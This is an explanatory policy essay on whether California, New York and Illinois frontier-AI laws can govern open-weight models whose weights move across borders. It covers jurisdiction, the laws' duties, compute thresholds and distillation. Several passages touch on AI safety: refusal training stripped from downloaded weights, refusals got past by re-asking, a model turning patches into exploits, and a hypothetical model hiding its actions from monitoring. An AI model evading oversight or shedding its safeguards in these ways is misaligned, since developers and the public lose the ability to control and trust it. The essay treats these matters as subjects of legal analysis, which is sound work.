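# Whether state and provincial AI laws can constrain models whose weights cross borders

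## Model weights, state borders and three kinds of legal power

State and provincial AI laws are rules that US states and Canadian provinces set for artificial intelligence. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws for the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, usually called frontier models. A state's authority mostly stops at its own borders. But a trained model is a computer file, so one company can produce it in California, another can run it on servers in Virginia or Singapore, and someone in Ontario can use it.

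Public debate often conflates three questions about whether a state law can constrain a model whose weights cross borders: whether the state may make the rule, whether it can enforce the rule, and whether the rule changes behavior. The answers can differ. A state may have the authority to forbid some conduct but no means of punishing a company in Beijing for it. A rule that no court ever applies may still change how a company in San Francisco tests its products, because the company would rather comply than be sued.

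### Weights, fine-tuning and remote inference

A large language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, through a very long series of multiplications and additions. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine the result. The developer sets them by training the model, which means running it on enormous quantities of text and repeatedly making small adjustments to the weights to improve the outputs. Training a frontier model can take thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Anyone with the weights, freely available software and enough hardware can then run the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

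Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights and uses about 104 billion of them at each step of producing an output, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot published the weights in November 2026 on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can download models. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists the few commands that start the model on a suitable machine.

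That makes Kimi K3.1 Pro an open-weight model. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and lets others use the model only through its service, such as a chat website or a connection for other companies' software. "Open-weight" is a narrower claim than "open source". Willison (2026) pointed out in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Moonshot attaches conditions to the preceding version's licence and consistently uses the narrower term.

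Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. It often costs a small fraction of the original training, though it can be a large undertaking. For example, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more training added. Anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune them to add or remove behaviors. Developers commonly train a model to refuse harmful requests, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, warned in 2026 that people with access to the weights can often undo this training easily (AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). AISI did not need to undo it when testing DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, because it could get past the occasional refusal by asking again.

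Inference means running a trained model, and remote inference means running it on a computer in one place for a user in another. When someone types a question into a chatbot, the text goes to a data centre and text comes back, but the weights stay in the data centre. A model can therefore enter a state as a file or as a service. Closed models normally enter only as a service, while open-weight models enter both ways. On the day Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, Willison found seven providers already selling access to it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, most at Moonshot's own price.

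### How easily the file moves

The size of the file is the number of weights multiplied by the space each one takes. For a model with a trillion weights stored at 4 bits each:

10¹² weights × 4 bits = 4 × 10¹² bits = 500 gigabytes

Copying the file over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, which many homes with fibre have, takes about 67 minutes. The file fits on a drive the size of a playing card.

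Real files come close to this. Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-weight model at 4 bits, took up 594 gigabytes on Hugging Face, according to Willison's *Kimi K2 Thinking*. Transferring it over the same connection would take 79 minutes. Its predecessor, with the same number of weights at higher precision, took up 1.03 terabytes. Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, would take about three and a half hours.

Outsiders can shrink the file further by rounding the weights more coarsely, which is called quantization. *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, a compressed version of Kimi K3, stores most of the weights at about two and a half bits each, which works out to roughly 900 gigabytes for 2.8 trillion weights. Its makers ask for donations to cover storage, so copying on this scale costs money, but hobbyists can afford it.

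Running the largest models is much harder than copying them. A high-end consumer graphics card has a few tens of gigabytes of memory, and Kimi K3 needs well over a terabyte at full size. Most of those who run it will be companies with racks of servers, and a regulator can find those companies more easily than it can find everyone with a copy of the file. But any given level of ability becomes easier to run over time. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the performance of the best models within a year. The hardware also need not be American. TechNode reported that Huawei had announced support for K3.1 Pro on its own systems.

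### The path of a model

A state might try to act at several points between a model's first training run and its effects on people. The table shows who controls each point.

| Point | What happens | Closed model | Open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Someone sets the weights | Developer | Developer |
| Storage | Someone keeps the weights and guards them against theft | Developer | Developer, until release |
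| Release | The model becomes available to others | Developer opens a service | Developer publishes the file |
| Hosting | A company keeps the weights on servers and sells access | Developer, or a partner under contract | Any company with the hardware |
| Download | Someone copies the file | Nobody, short of a theft or leak | Anyone |
| Modification | Someone fine-tunes or compresses the model | Developer, or customers using its tools | Anyone with a copy |
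| Running | A computer produces outputs | Developer or its partner | Anyone with a copy and the hardware |
| Use on a person | Someone applies an output to an individual, for example in a hiring decision | Customer, whom the developer can cut off | Anyone, often out of the developer's sight |

A closed developer can watch for misuse, fix flaws in its safeguards, ban a user, or withdraw the model. AISI describes these options as permanently lost once the weights are public. A state with influence over a closed developer can use that one company to influence the model from development to use. With an open model, that influence ends at release, and the state then has to deal separately with each host, modifier and user.

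Kimi K3.1 Pro took both paths in turn. Moonshot offered it through its own apps in late October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Until it published them, the company could alter or withdraw the model for everyone. Afterwards it could do so only for customers of its own service. Downloads of two earlier Moonshot models suggest the scale of a recall. Hugging Face lists about 1.8 million each for Kimi K2.5 and K2.6. Repeat downloads inflate these counts, so there are fewer separate holders, but nobody has a list of them.

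Developers can keep some control over released weights through contract. The Kimi K3 licence, as Willison quotes it, requires a company that sells access to hosted models to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if the company and its affiliates took in more than $20 million over twelve months. The licence gives Moonshot a claim against large hosts that care about being sued, but it does not physically stop anyone, and the claim is Moonshot's to pursue, not a state's.

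Legislators have considered later points on the path as well as early ones. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have extended to models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ computing operations, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. A person who stripped the refusals out of a downloaded model on a small budget would have used far less computing than that.

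### Where open-weight models stand in late 2026

Open-weight models are some months behind closed ones, and the best are Chinese. If the gap were years, a state could concentrate on the closed developers and lose little. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each leading open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests and found the day a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest open-weight score, 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model by then scored 368. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

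The 93-day gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights, and it widens by a day each day until the next strong open-weight release. Averages are steadier. In a May analysis using a different index, Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

Open-weight models seem to trail closed ones by somewhat more in cyberattack skills, one of the abilities that worry governments most. AISI measured a gap of 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and Epoch AI measured 6 to 7 months in October. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model in this field at its release but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. These comparisons include only models the public can use. Laboratories may hold better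 ones privately, as Raschka notes, so the real gap could be larger.

A model some months behind the leading ones can still be used to do serious damage. In an experiment that Epoch AI published in October 2026, GLM-5.3 took security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each.

For a state legislature, the developer's location probably matters more than the exact number of days. The companies behind Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek are Chinese, so the people who decide how to train the strongest open-weight models, and whether to release them, work outside the United States and Canada. A state may first encounter such a model when someone hosts or downloads it, after the developer's part is over.

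### Three kinds of legal power

Lawyers divide a government's authority over a person or an event into three powers. The American Society of International Law's *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014), a chapter in a handbook for judges, defines them for countries, but the division works equally well for a US state or a province.

The power to prescribe is the power to make a rule that applies to particular conduct. Its most familiar basis is territory, which lets a government regulate what people do within its borders. The American Law Institute's summary of the law, which H2O's *Territorial Principle* excerpts, also recognises a country's power to make law for conduct elsewhere that has a substantial effect within its territory. The US Supreme Court applied the same idea between US states in *Strassheim v. Daily* (1911), in which Michigan wanted to try a man arrested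 in Illinois. Justice Holmes wrote that a state may punish acts done outside it that were intended to cause harm inside it and did so, "if the state should succeed in getting him within its power". The federal Constitution further limits state rules that affect other states, and Canada's constitution sets its own limits on provincial laws.

Holmes's condition points to the other two powers. The power to adjudicate is the power to bring a person or company before the state's courts. Since *International Shoe Co. v. Washington* (1945), the Supreme Court has asked whether a defendant who is not present in the state has "minimum contacts" with it, enough to make the lawsuit fair. Lawyers call this authority over a particular defendant personal jurisdiction.

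The power to enforce is the power to compel compliance or punish noncompliance, for example by seizing property. It is mainly territorial, and the American Society of International Law gives two examples of how far it can differ from the other powers. American authorities may not seize property abroad to satisfy an American judgment, even if the rule was valid and the court had authority over the defendant. Conversely, a foreign judgment can be collected from assets in the United States even if an American court could never have heard the original case.

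Suppose a state forbids anyone to publish the weights of a powerful model without first testing it for dangerous abilities. A company in Beijing publishes the weights of an untested model anyway, and a fraudster uses it to steal a state resident's savings. The state can argue that it may make the rule because the harm occurred at home. Its courts may well doubt that uploading a file to a website open to the whole world counts as a contact with that state in particular. If the company has no office, bank account or paying customers in the country, a judgment against it might collect nothing. The fraudster, the company that hosted the model and the website that distributed the file are other possible defendants. The same three issues arise for each of them, but the answers differ.

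### Four meanings of "constrain"

People who disagree about whether state laws can constrain AI models often have different results in mind.

One is a change in what the developer does before release. A law can lead a company to test a model more thoroughly, guard the weights better, publish a safety plan, or decide against releasing the weights at all. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), the state's law on frontier developers, rests partly on this idea, and its stated purposes include that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". These changes have effects outside the state, because a model made safer in California is the same model in Texas. But they depend on the developer being within the state's reach or wanting to do business there.

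Another is a limit on copies, which means keeping the weights from spreading or removing them from places where people can get them. Of the four, it is the hardest to achieve partially. If a state persuaded nine of ten download sites to delete a model, the tenth could still supply as many new copies as anyone wanted, each taking an hour or a few hours to download.

A state can also try to limit how models are used inside its territory. It might forbid employers from letting a model reject job applicants on its own, or require companies that host models to refuse certain services to residents. The weights remain in circulation, and the developer may never hear of the rule. Hospitals, employers, schools and hosting companies are responsible for complying. They are easy to locate and usually hold licences they could lose. A person who runs a downloaded model on a private machine is much harder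 to detect.

Finally, a law can make someone pay for harm after it happens, and the prospect of paying may make people more careful. This requires a defendant with assets that a court can reach and a convincing link between the defendant's actions and the injury. With a closed model, the developer is an obvious candidate. With an open-weight model, the court may have to divide responsibility among the company that trained it, a stranger who fine-tuned it to remove its refusals, a host who rented out the hardware and the person who typed the request. It may also be impossible to identify whoever is most at fault.

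## What the California, New York and Illinois laws require

The three states that have enacted laws for frontier developers use mostly the same wording. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed a first version in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced much of the original text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Illinois's SB 315 became law on 6 July 2026 and also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but two of its main duties start a year later.

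All three laws rely mainly on disclosure. A developer decides for itself how to manage the worst risks from its models and publishes its plan. It faces a penalty if it departs from the plan or fails to report a serious incident. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, defends this approach on the grounds that the companies hold much of the expertise and governments still lack evidence about the risks. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, adds in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that the technology changes faster than detailed rules could. The drawback is that how strict the law is depends heavily on what each company writes.

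### Whom the laws cover

All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model, trained on broad data, whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes any further training the developer adds. For a sense of scale, take a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second:

10²⁶ operations ÷ 10¹⁵ operations per second = 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 3,200 years

Ten thousand such chips working in parallel would need about 116 days.

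A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained such a model or has started to, so the laws can apply months before a model is finished. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, so a small laboratory inside a big technology group counts as large. New York's original version also included a test of whether the computing for a model had cost more than $100 million, but the amendment dropped it. Of the three states, only New York exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state.

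Most of the duties fall only on large developers. A smaller frontier developer must still publish a basic report when it releases a model, report serious incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the main penalty sections of all three laws cover only large developers, so a smaller one that ignored these duties would face no fine under those sections. The California Legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that their models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

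"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning in these laws. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
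- escape the control of its developer or user.

Ordinary fraud, biased hiring decisions and a cyberattack that costs $100 million all fall outside this definition.

### What triggers each duty

A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, a document explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. This duty applies even before the developer releases a model. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer would consider a model's abilities dangerous, how it reviews its safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house, and how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by outsiders or its own staff. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

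Each law also requires the company to comply with the framework it has written, which makes the framework binding. None of the laws specifies how low the danger thresholds must be or which safeguards are good enough, and a company may weaken its framework if it publishes and justifies the change. New York requires slightly more than the others. Its amended act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" each topic, while California and Illinois require a description of how it "approaches" them.

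Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. The summaries can cover models the public doesn't know about, and they are exempt from public-records requests.

Deploying a model triggers the transparency report, and all three laws define deployment as making a model "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Anyone who downloads a set of weights can do all of these things, so publishing weights counts as deployment, as does opening a chat service. Giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it does not count, and Illinois adds research to that exception. An open release would fit the research exception poorly, because anyone can use the weights for any purpose.

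The developer must publish the report before or when it deploys a new model. The basic version gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A substantially modified version of the model requires a new report. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must keep the full text for five years and, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, describe what they removed and why.

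A developer must also report critical safety incidents, which the laws limit to four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changing or stealing them, if this results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

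California gives the developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give it 72 hours from learning enough to form a reasonable belief that one has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three require the developer to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

If someone steals a frontier model and copies it abroad, the theft counts as the first kind of incident, and becomes reportable under any of the three laws, only once somebody is hurt. There may be many copies by then.

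Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A company must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the company may insist on security measures, such as having the auditor read them on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

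Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) directs the auditor to judge whether the company substantially complied with the section on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. An auditor can therefore find that a company broke its promises. But a company with weak promises could pass, because the law does not require the auditor to decide whether the model is safe.

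| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Safety framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers; summaries must be machine-readable |
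| Internal-use summaries | Large developers, normally every 3 months | Same | Same |
| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Alert for imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly, large developers |
| Registration | No | Large developers, renewed every 2 years | Large developers, renewed every year |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
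| Main penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Sues for the main penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Stated territorial limit | None | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Registration only |

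### Penalties and enforcers

The attorney general of each state can sue a large developer that fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or violates its own framework. Illinois's attorney general can also sue a developer that fails to have an audit done. The fine depends on how serious the violation is. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum for a first violation equals 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers it is a much smaller share. Fines for several violations could add up, but a company that cared only about the fine might well decide to pay it. It may worry more about a public lawsuit or about employees disclosing what they know.

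Members of the public cannot sue under the New York or Illinois law, and only the attorney general can recover California's penalty. California and Illinois protect employees who work on safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities. In California, an employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees.

New York's new office can also write further rules, including new reporting requirements, without new legislation. The Department of Financial Services opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

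Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) linked the portal to fines of $1 million and more. The registration section sets a smaller penalty of $1,000 for each day without a valid filing, or $365,000 for a full year, plus the company's unpaid share of the office's costs. This penalty is in addition to others, and a registration statement is arguably a document that the act requires a company to submit, so the attorney general might also seek the larger fine.

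These laws leave a state's older powers in place. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over an attack on Hugging Face by the company's experimental models. The first page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws instead of SB 53's penalty section.

### Where each law applies

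New York's RAISE Act has the clearest territorial limit. It applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York ...". This is a nexus clause, a provision that limits a law to conduct or products with a stated connection to the state. The required connection is loose, since the act still seems to cover a model trained in California and served from Virginia if New Yorkers can use it.

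The clause concerns the model's location, not the developer's. A company with a closed model could try to stay outside the act by keeping its operations out of New York and blocking users there. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't have that option. If a stranger runs a copy on a server in Albany, the model is operating in New York, even if the developer has never done business in the state. Read literally, the act would then require the developer to report incidents and, if the developer is large, to publish a framework. Whether New York could constitutionally apply the act so broadly, or bring the developer to court, is a separate question.

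SB 53 has no nexus clause. It defines a frontier developer without mentioning California, and its duties apply to every frontier developer, so read literally it would cover a frontier developer in Beijing that has never had a Californian customer. Any limit would have to come from other law, such as the constitutional rules that affect all state legislation. In his signing statement, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* quotes, Governor Gavin Newsom spoke of shaping AI policy "beyond our borders", but he was describing California as a blueprint for other states, not claiming authority over conduct in them.

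The Illinois law falls between the other two. It has no general nexus clause, so its duties on frameworks, transparency reports, incidents and audits have no stated territorial limit, and neither do California's duties. Only the registration section mentions territory. It requires a large developer to have a current filing if it builds, releases or runs a frontier model even partly in Illinois. That section closely follows New York's, but the Illinois legislature did not include a counterpart to New York's separate clause on scope. A court might treat the omission as deliberate, or it might read a limit into the law to avoid a constitutional problem.

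If a developer trained a closed model in Texas and blocked all users in California, New York and Illinois, the RAISE Act and the Illinois registration rule would not apply. The rest of the Illinois law and all of SB 53 would still apply as worded.

### What the laws leave alone

None of the three laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. New York and Illinois have registration rules that are a little like licensing, since a large developer cannot legally operate in either state without a filing. The filing identifies the company, its offices in the state, its major owners and its contact people. The laws do not require it to include safety test results, and they do not let officials refuse it because a model is dangerous.

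The laws also do not forbid any particular kind of release, such as publishing the weights of a model that can help make a biological weapon. But if a company promises in its own framework to keep any model above a certain danger threshold closed, publishing such a model breaks the law. The penalty sections provide only for monetary penalties and do not mention orders to postpone a release or take a file down, so a state that wanted such an order would probably have to rely on another law.

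The duties also fall on the company that trained the model. A website that distributes the weights, a company that hosts the model for paying customers, and a person who runs it at home have no duties under these laws unless they are frontier developers themselves. Fine-tuning a downloaded model does not normally make someone a frontier developer. In California and New York, a frontier developer must have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations of its own, and most people who fine-tune a model use a tiny fraction of that.

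Loose drafting in the New York and Illinois laws could worry hosting companies. Both laws impose a daily fine for failing to register, which applies if "any person" develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" in the state without the required filing. Neither law defines "large frontier model", and a company that hosts someone else's model could be said to operate it. The better reading is that hosts are not subject to the fine, because it applies only when a required filing is missing, and the section requires filings only from large frontier developers.

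### A release under all three laws

Suppose a San Francisco company with yearly revenue of $800 million starts training its first frontier model in September 2027. It plans to publish the weights on 1 June 2028 and does all its work in California until then.

The company becomes a large frontier developer when it begins training, before it releases the model. SB 53 requires it to have a published framework from that point, with no grace period. Illinois's framework and audit duties also begin on 1 January 2028, even though the company has done nothing in Illinois, because they have no territorial limit. The RAISE Act does not apply at this stage.

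In February, employees start using an early version to write code. The company must send California and Illinois summaries of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from this use. It also gives copies to outside testers, which is not deployment, so the company does not need a transparency report. But if a tester runs the model in New York, the model is operating there, and the RAISE Act arguably begins to apply.

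In April, engineers discover that the model has been hiding its actions from the monitoring system during ordinary work. If this materially raises catastrophic risk, the company has 15 days to tell California and 72 hours to tell Illinois, so in practice it has to work to the shorter deadline.

The company must publish its transparency report by the time the weights go online. The report has to mention general restrictions on use, which for an open-weight model would mostly be the terms of its licence. Illinois also requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable. Because people in New York and Illinois can download the weights immediately, releasing them very probably counts as deploying the model in both states, so the company must have registered there beforehand.

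The company does not need official approval for the release. But suppose it promised in its framework to keep any model closed if tests show that the model gives expert-level help with biological weapons, and tests showed that this one does. All three attorneys general could sue, but the weights would remain online. If each treated the release as a single first violation, the combined maximum penalty would be $3 million, or less than 0.4 percent of the company's revenue.

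After releasing a model, the company must continue to review its framework, report internal-use risks and hire an auditor every year. Illinois requires the company to keep each unredacted audit report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. That period ends five years after a company shuts down a closed model, but it may never end for published weights, because others can go on copying them.

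The company must publish a new transparency report if it publishes a substantially improved version of the model. When someone outside the company removes the model's refusals and publishes the result, neither that person nor the company has to publish or report anything.

Now suppose the altered model, running without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack that causes $2 billion in property damage in Ohio. Once the original developer learns of the attack, it must report it to California, New York and Illinois, even though the harm occurred elsewhere. But none of the three states explicitly requires the developer to monitor downloaded copies, so it may not find out for some time. If a person closely directed the attack throughout, it would not meet the definition of a catastrophic risk, and the developer might not have to report it. The attacker would probably have broken several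 computer-crime laws, but not SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315.

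## Which open-weight models the laws cover

The leading open-weight models of 2026 were probably trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the California, New York and Illinois laws. If so, the duties in those laws don't apply to them, however capable they are. Developers don't always say how much computing they used, so outsiders usually have to estimate it.

### Estimating the computing behind a model

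The standard estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Active weights are the ones a model uses for each token, and in many recent models they are only a small share of the total. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per active weight for each token. Making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the weight afterwards takes about four more operations.

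Take two earlier models. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 37 billion active weights, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi K2*, reported 32 billion active weights and 15.5 trillion tokens for Moonshot's model of that year:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations

The initial training of each model used about a thirtieth of the computing needed to reach the threshold. The laws also count later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and the developer adjusts its weights to favor whatever worked. Those stages would have had to use about thirty times as much computing as the initial training for either model to cross the threshold.

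### The models of 2026

Kimi K3 is much bigger. The newsletter arxiviq, in *Kimi K3*, summarises Moonshot's technical report and puts the active weights at 104.2 billion, but gives no token count. The formula can still show how many tokens K3 would have needed:

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 104.2 × 10⁹) ≈ 160 trillion tokens

To reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, Moonshot's Kimi K3 would have needed more than ten times as many training tokens as K2. If it used 40 trillion tokens, its initial training took about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, a quarter of the threshold. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 49 billion active weights, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* in the newsletter genaiassembling. It would have needed 340 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, 23 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 used.

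| Model | Active weights | Tokens needed to reach 10²⁶ operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 450 trillion |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 520 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 340 trillion |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 104 billion | 160 trillion |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | 104 billion | 160 trillion, including K3's |

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the hardest model to place. Moonshot made it by giving K3 much more training, and both stages count because the same company did them. Reinforcement learning may account for a lot of the total. According to genaiassembling, Moonshot created 51.2 million small virtual machines to train and evaluate K3 alone, and also trained nine specialised "teacher" versions before combining their skills in a single model. SB 53 doesn't make clear whether the computing used to train the teachers counts towards the final model's total.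 K3.1 Pro is more likely to exceed the threshold than any other model in the table, but the public figures don't settle whether it does.

Compute estimates are harder to find for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and for Amazon Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model. TrendForce's *Kimi K3 Dominates Global Open-Source Models* (2026) dates Qwen 3.8 Max to August.

Grok 3, an older American model, is a clearer case. Elon Musk's company xAI released it in February 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that it was the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) reports that Musk confirmed the plan a year after the model's release. Releasing the weights would make Grok 3 an open-weight model above the threshold. Even then, xAI could argue that it owed no transparency report, because SB 53 requires one for a "new" frontier model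 or a substantially modified one, and xAI was selling access to Grok 3 before the law existed.

More models will exceed a fixed compute threshold as training runs grow. Epoch AI projects around 30 notable models, open and closed, above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

### Which developers count as large

Amazon and Alibaba have far more than $500 million in annual revenue. So does xAI once its parent company, SpaceX, is included. Moonshot and DeepSeek are harder to judge because neither publishes regular accounts. DeepSeek's founder also controls a hedge fund, High-Flyer, and the revenue test adds together companies under common control. Moonshot has told investors that it plans to list in Hong Kong, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3*, and a prospectus would probably show whether it meets the threshold. The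 test is based on revenue in the previous calendar year, so a company whose sales grew sharply in 2026 might not count as large until 2027.

SB 53's framework and transparency duties apply only to a developer's frontier models, whatever the developer's revenue. A company with a closed frontier model could publish the weights of a smaller, non-frontier model without a transparency report. The law encourages but doesn't require developers to report serious incidents involving these smaller models.

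### Cheaper training and distillation

The compute threshold is a stand-in for dangerous ability, and it becomes less reliable as training methods improve. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) claims that K3's design and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2. If that gain held at larger scale, a model that would have taken 10²⁶ operations to train with K2's methods would take 4 × 10²⁵ with K3's. The law would cover only the version trained with K2's methods, though both would be equally capable.

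Companies with fewer chips have the most to gain from such savings. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in one year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. Finding the savings can also take a lot of computing. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* bases the finding in its title on OpenAI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). The laws don't count failed experiments and abandoned designs toward the finished model's computing total.

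Distillation, which trains one model (usually a smaller one) on the outputs of a stronger one, weakens the connection further. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, on step-by-step solutions produced by its large R1 model. The small models picked up much of R1's reasoning ability, according to Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 shockwave chinese dominate open frontier models*. Under SB 53, the compute total for each small model would include the original Qwen or Llama training and DeepSeek's fine-tuning. R1's training would apparently not count, because DeepSeek used R1 to generate the data and didn't modify R1 itself.

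American developers also train their models on the output of Chinese models. Counterpoint Research reports that Thinking Machines, a US company, used data generated by Kimi K2.5 in the later training of its open model Inkling. Mowshowitz thinks Moonshot distilled K3 partly from Anthropic's Claude, but that distillation explains only some of K3's ability.

The first version of New York's law covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the new model cost more than $5 million, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act*. The final version leaves out distilled models, MultiState noted.

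The clause was narrower than it sounds. The model being distilled had to be a frontier model itself, which under that text also required computing costs above $100 million, so distilling from Kimi K2 would not have counted. The developer also had to have spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. The text described distillation as producing a smaller model with similar capabilities, so K3 might not have qualified, because it may not be smaller than the Claude models it learned from. New York would also have had to prove where the training data came from. Even so, the clause could have covered a powerful model that a well-funded developer had trained cheaply, and none of the three laws now has a way to do that.

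### Fine-tuning a published frontier model

SB 53 counts the computing power used in the original training run and in any later changes "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Suppose a company publishes a model that took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and a start-up fine-tunes it with another 10²² operations. The new version is still a frontier model because its total is above the law's threshold.

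That doesn't make the start-up a frontier developer, because it has itself used only one ten-thousandth of the computing the threshold requires. The threshold includes earlier training, so the start-up arguably inherits the original computing. But that reading would make a frontier developer of anyone who made a small change to the model on a rented machine, which is hard to square with the California Legislature's stated wish to spare smaller companies.

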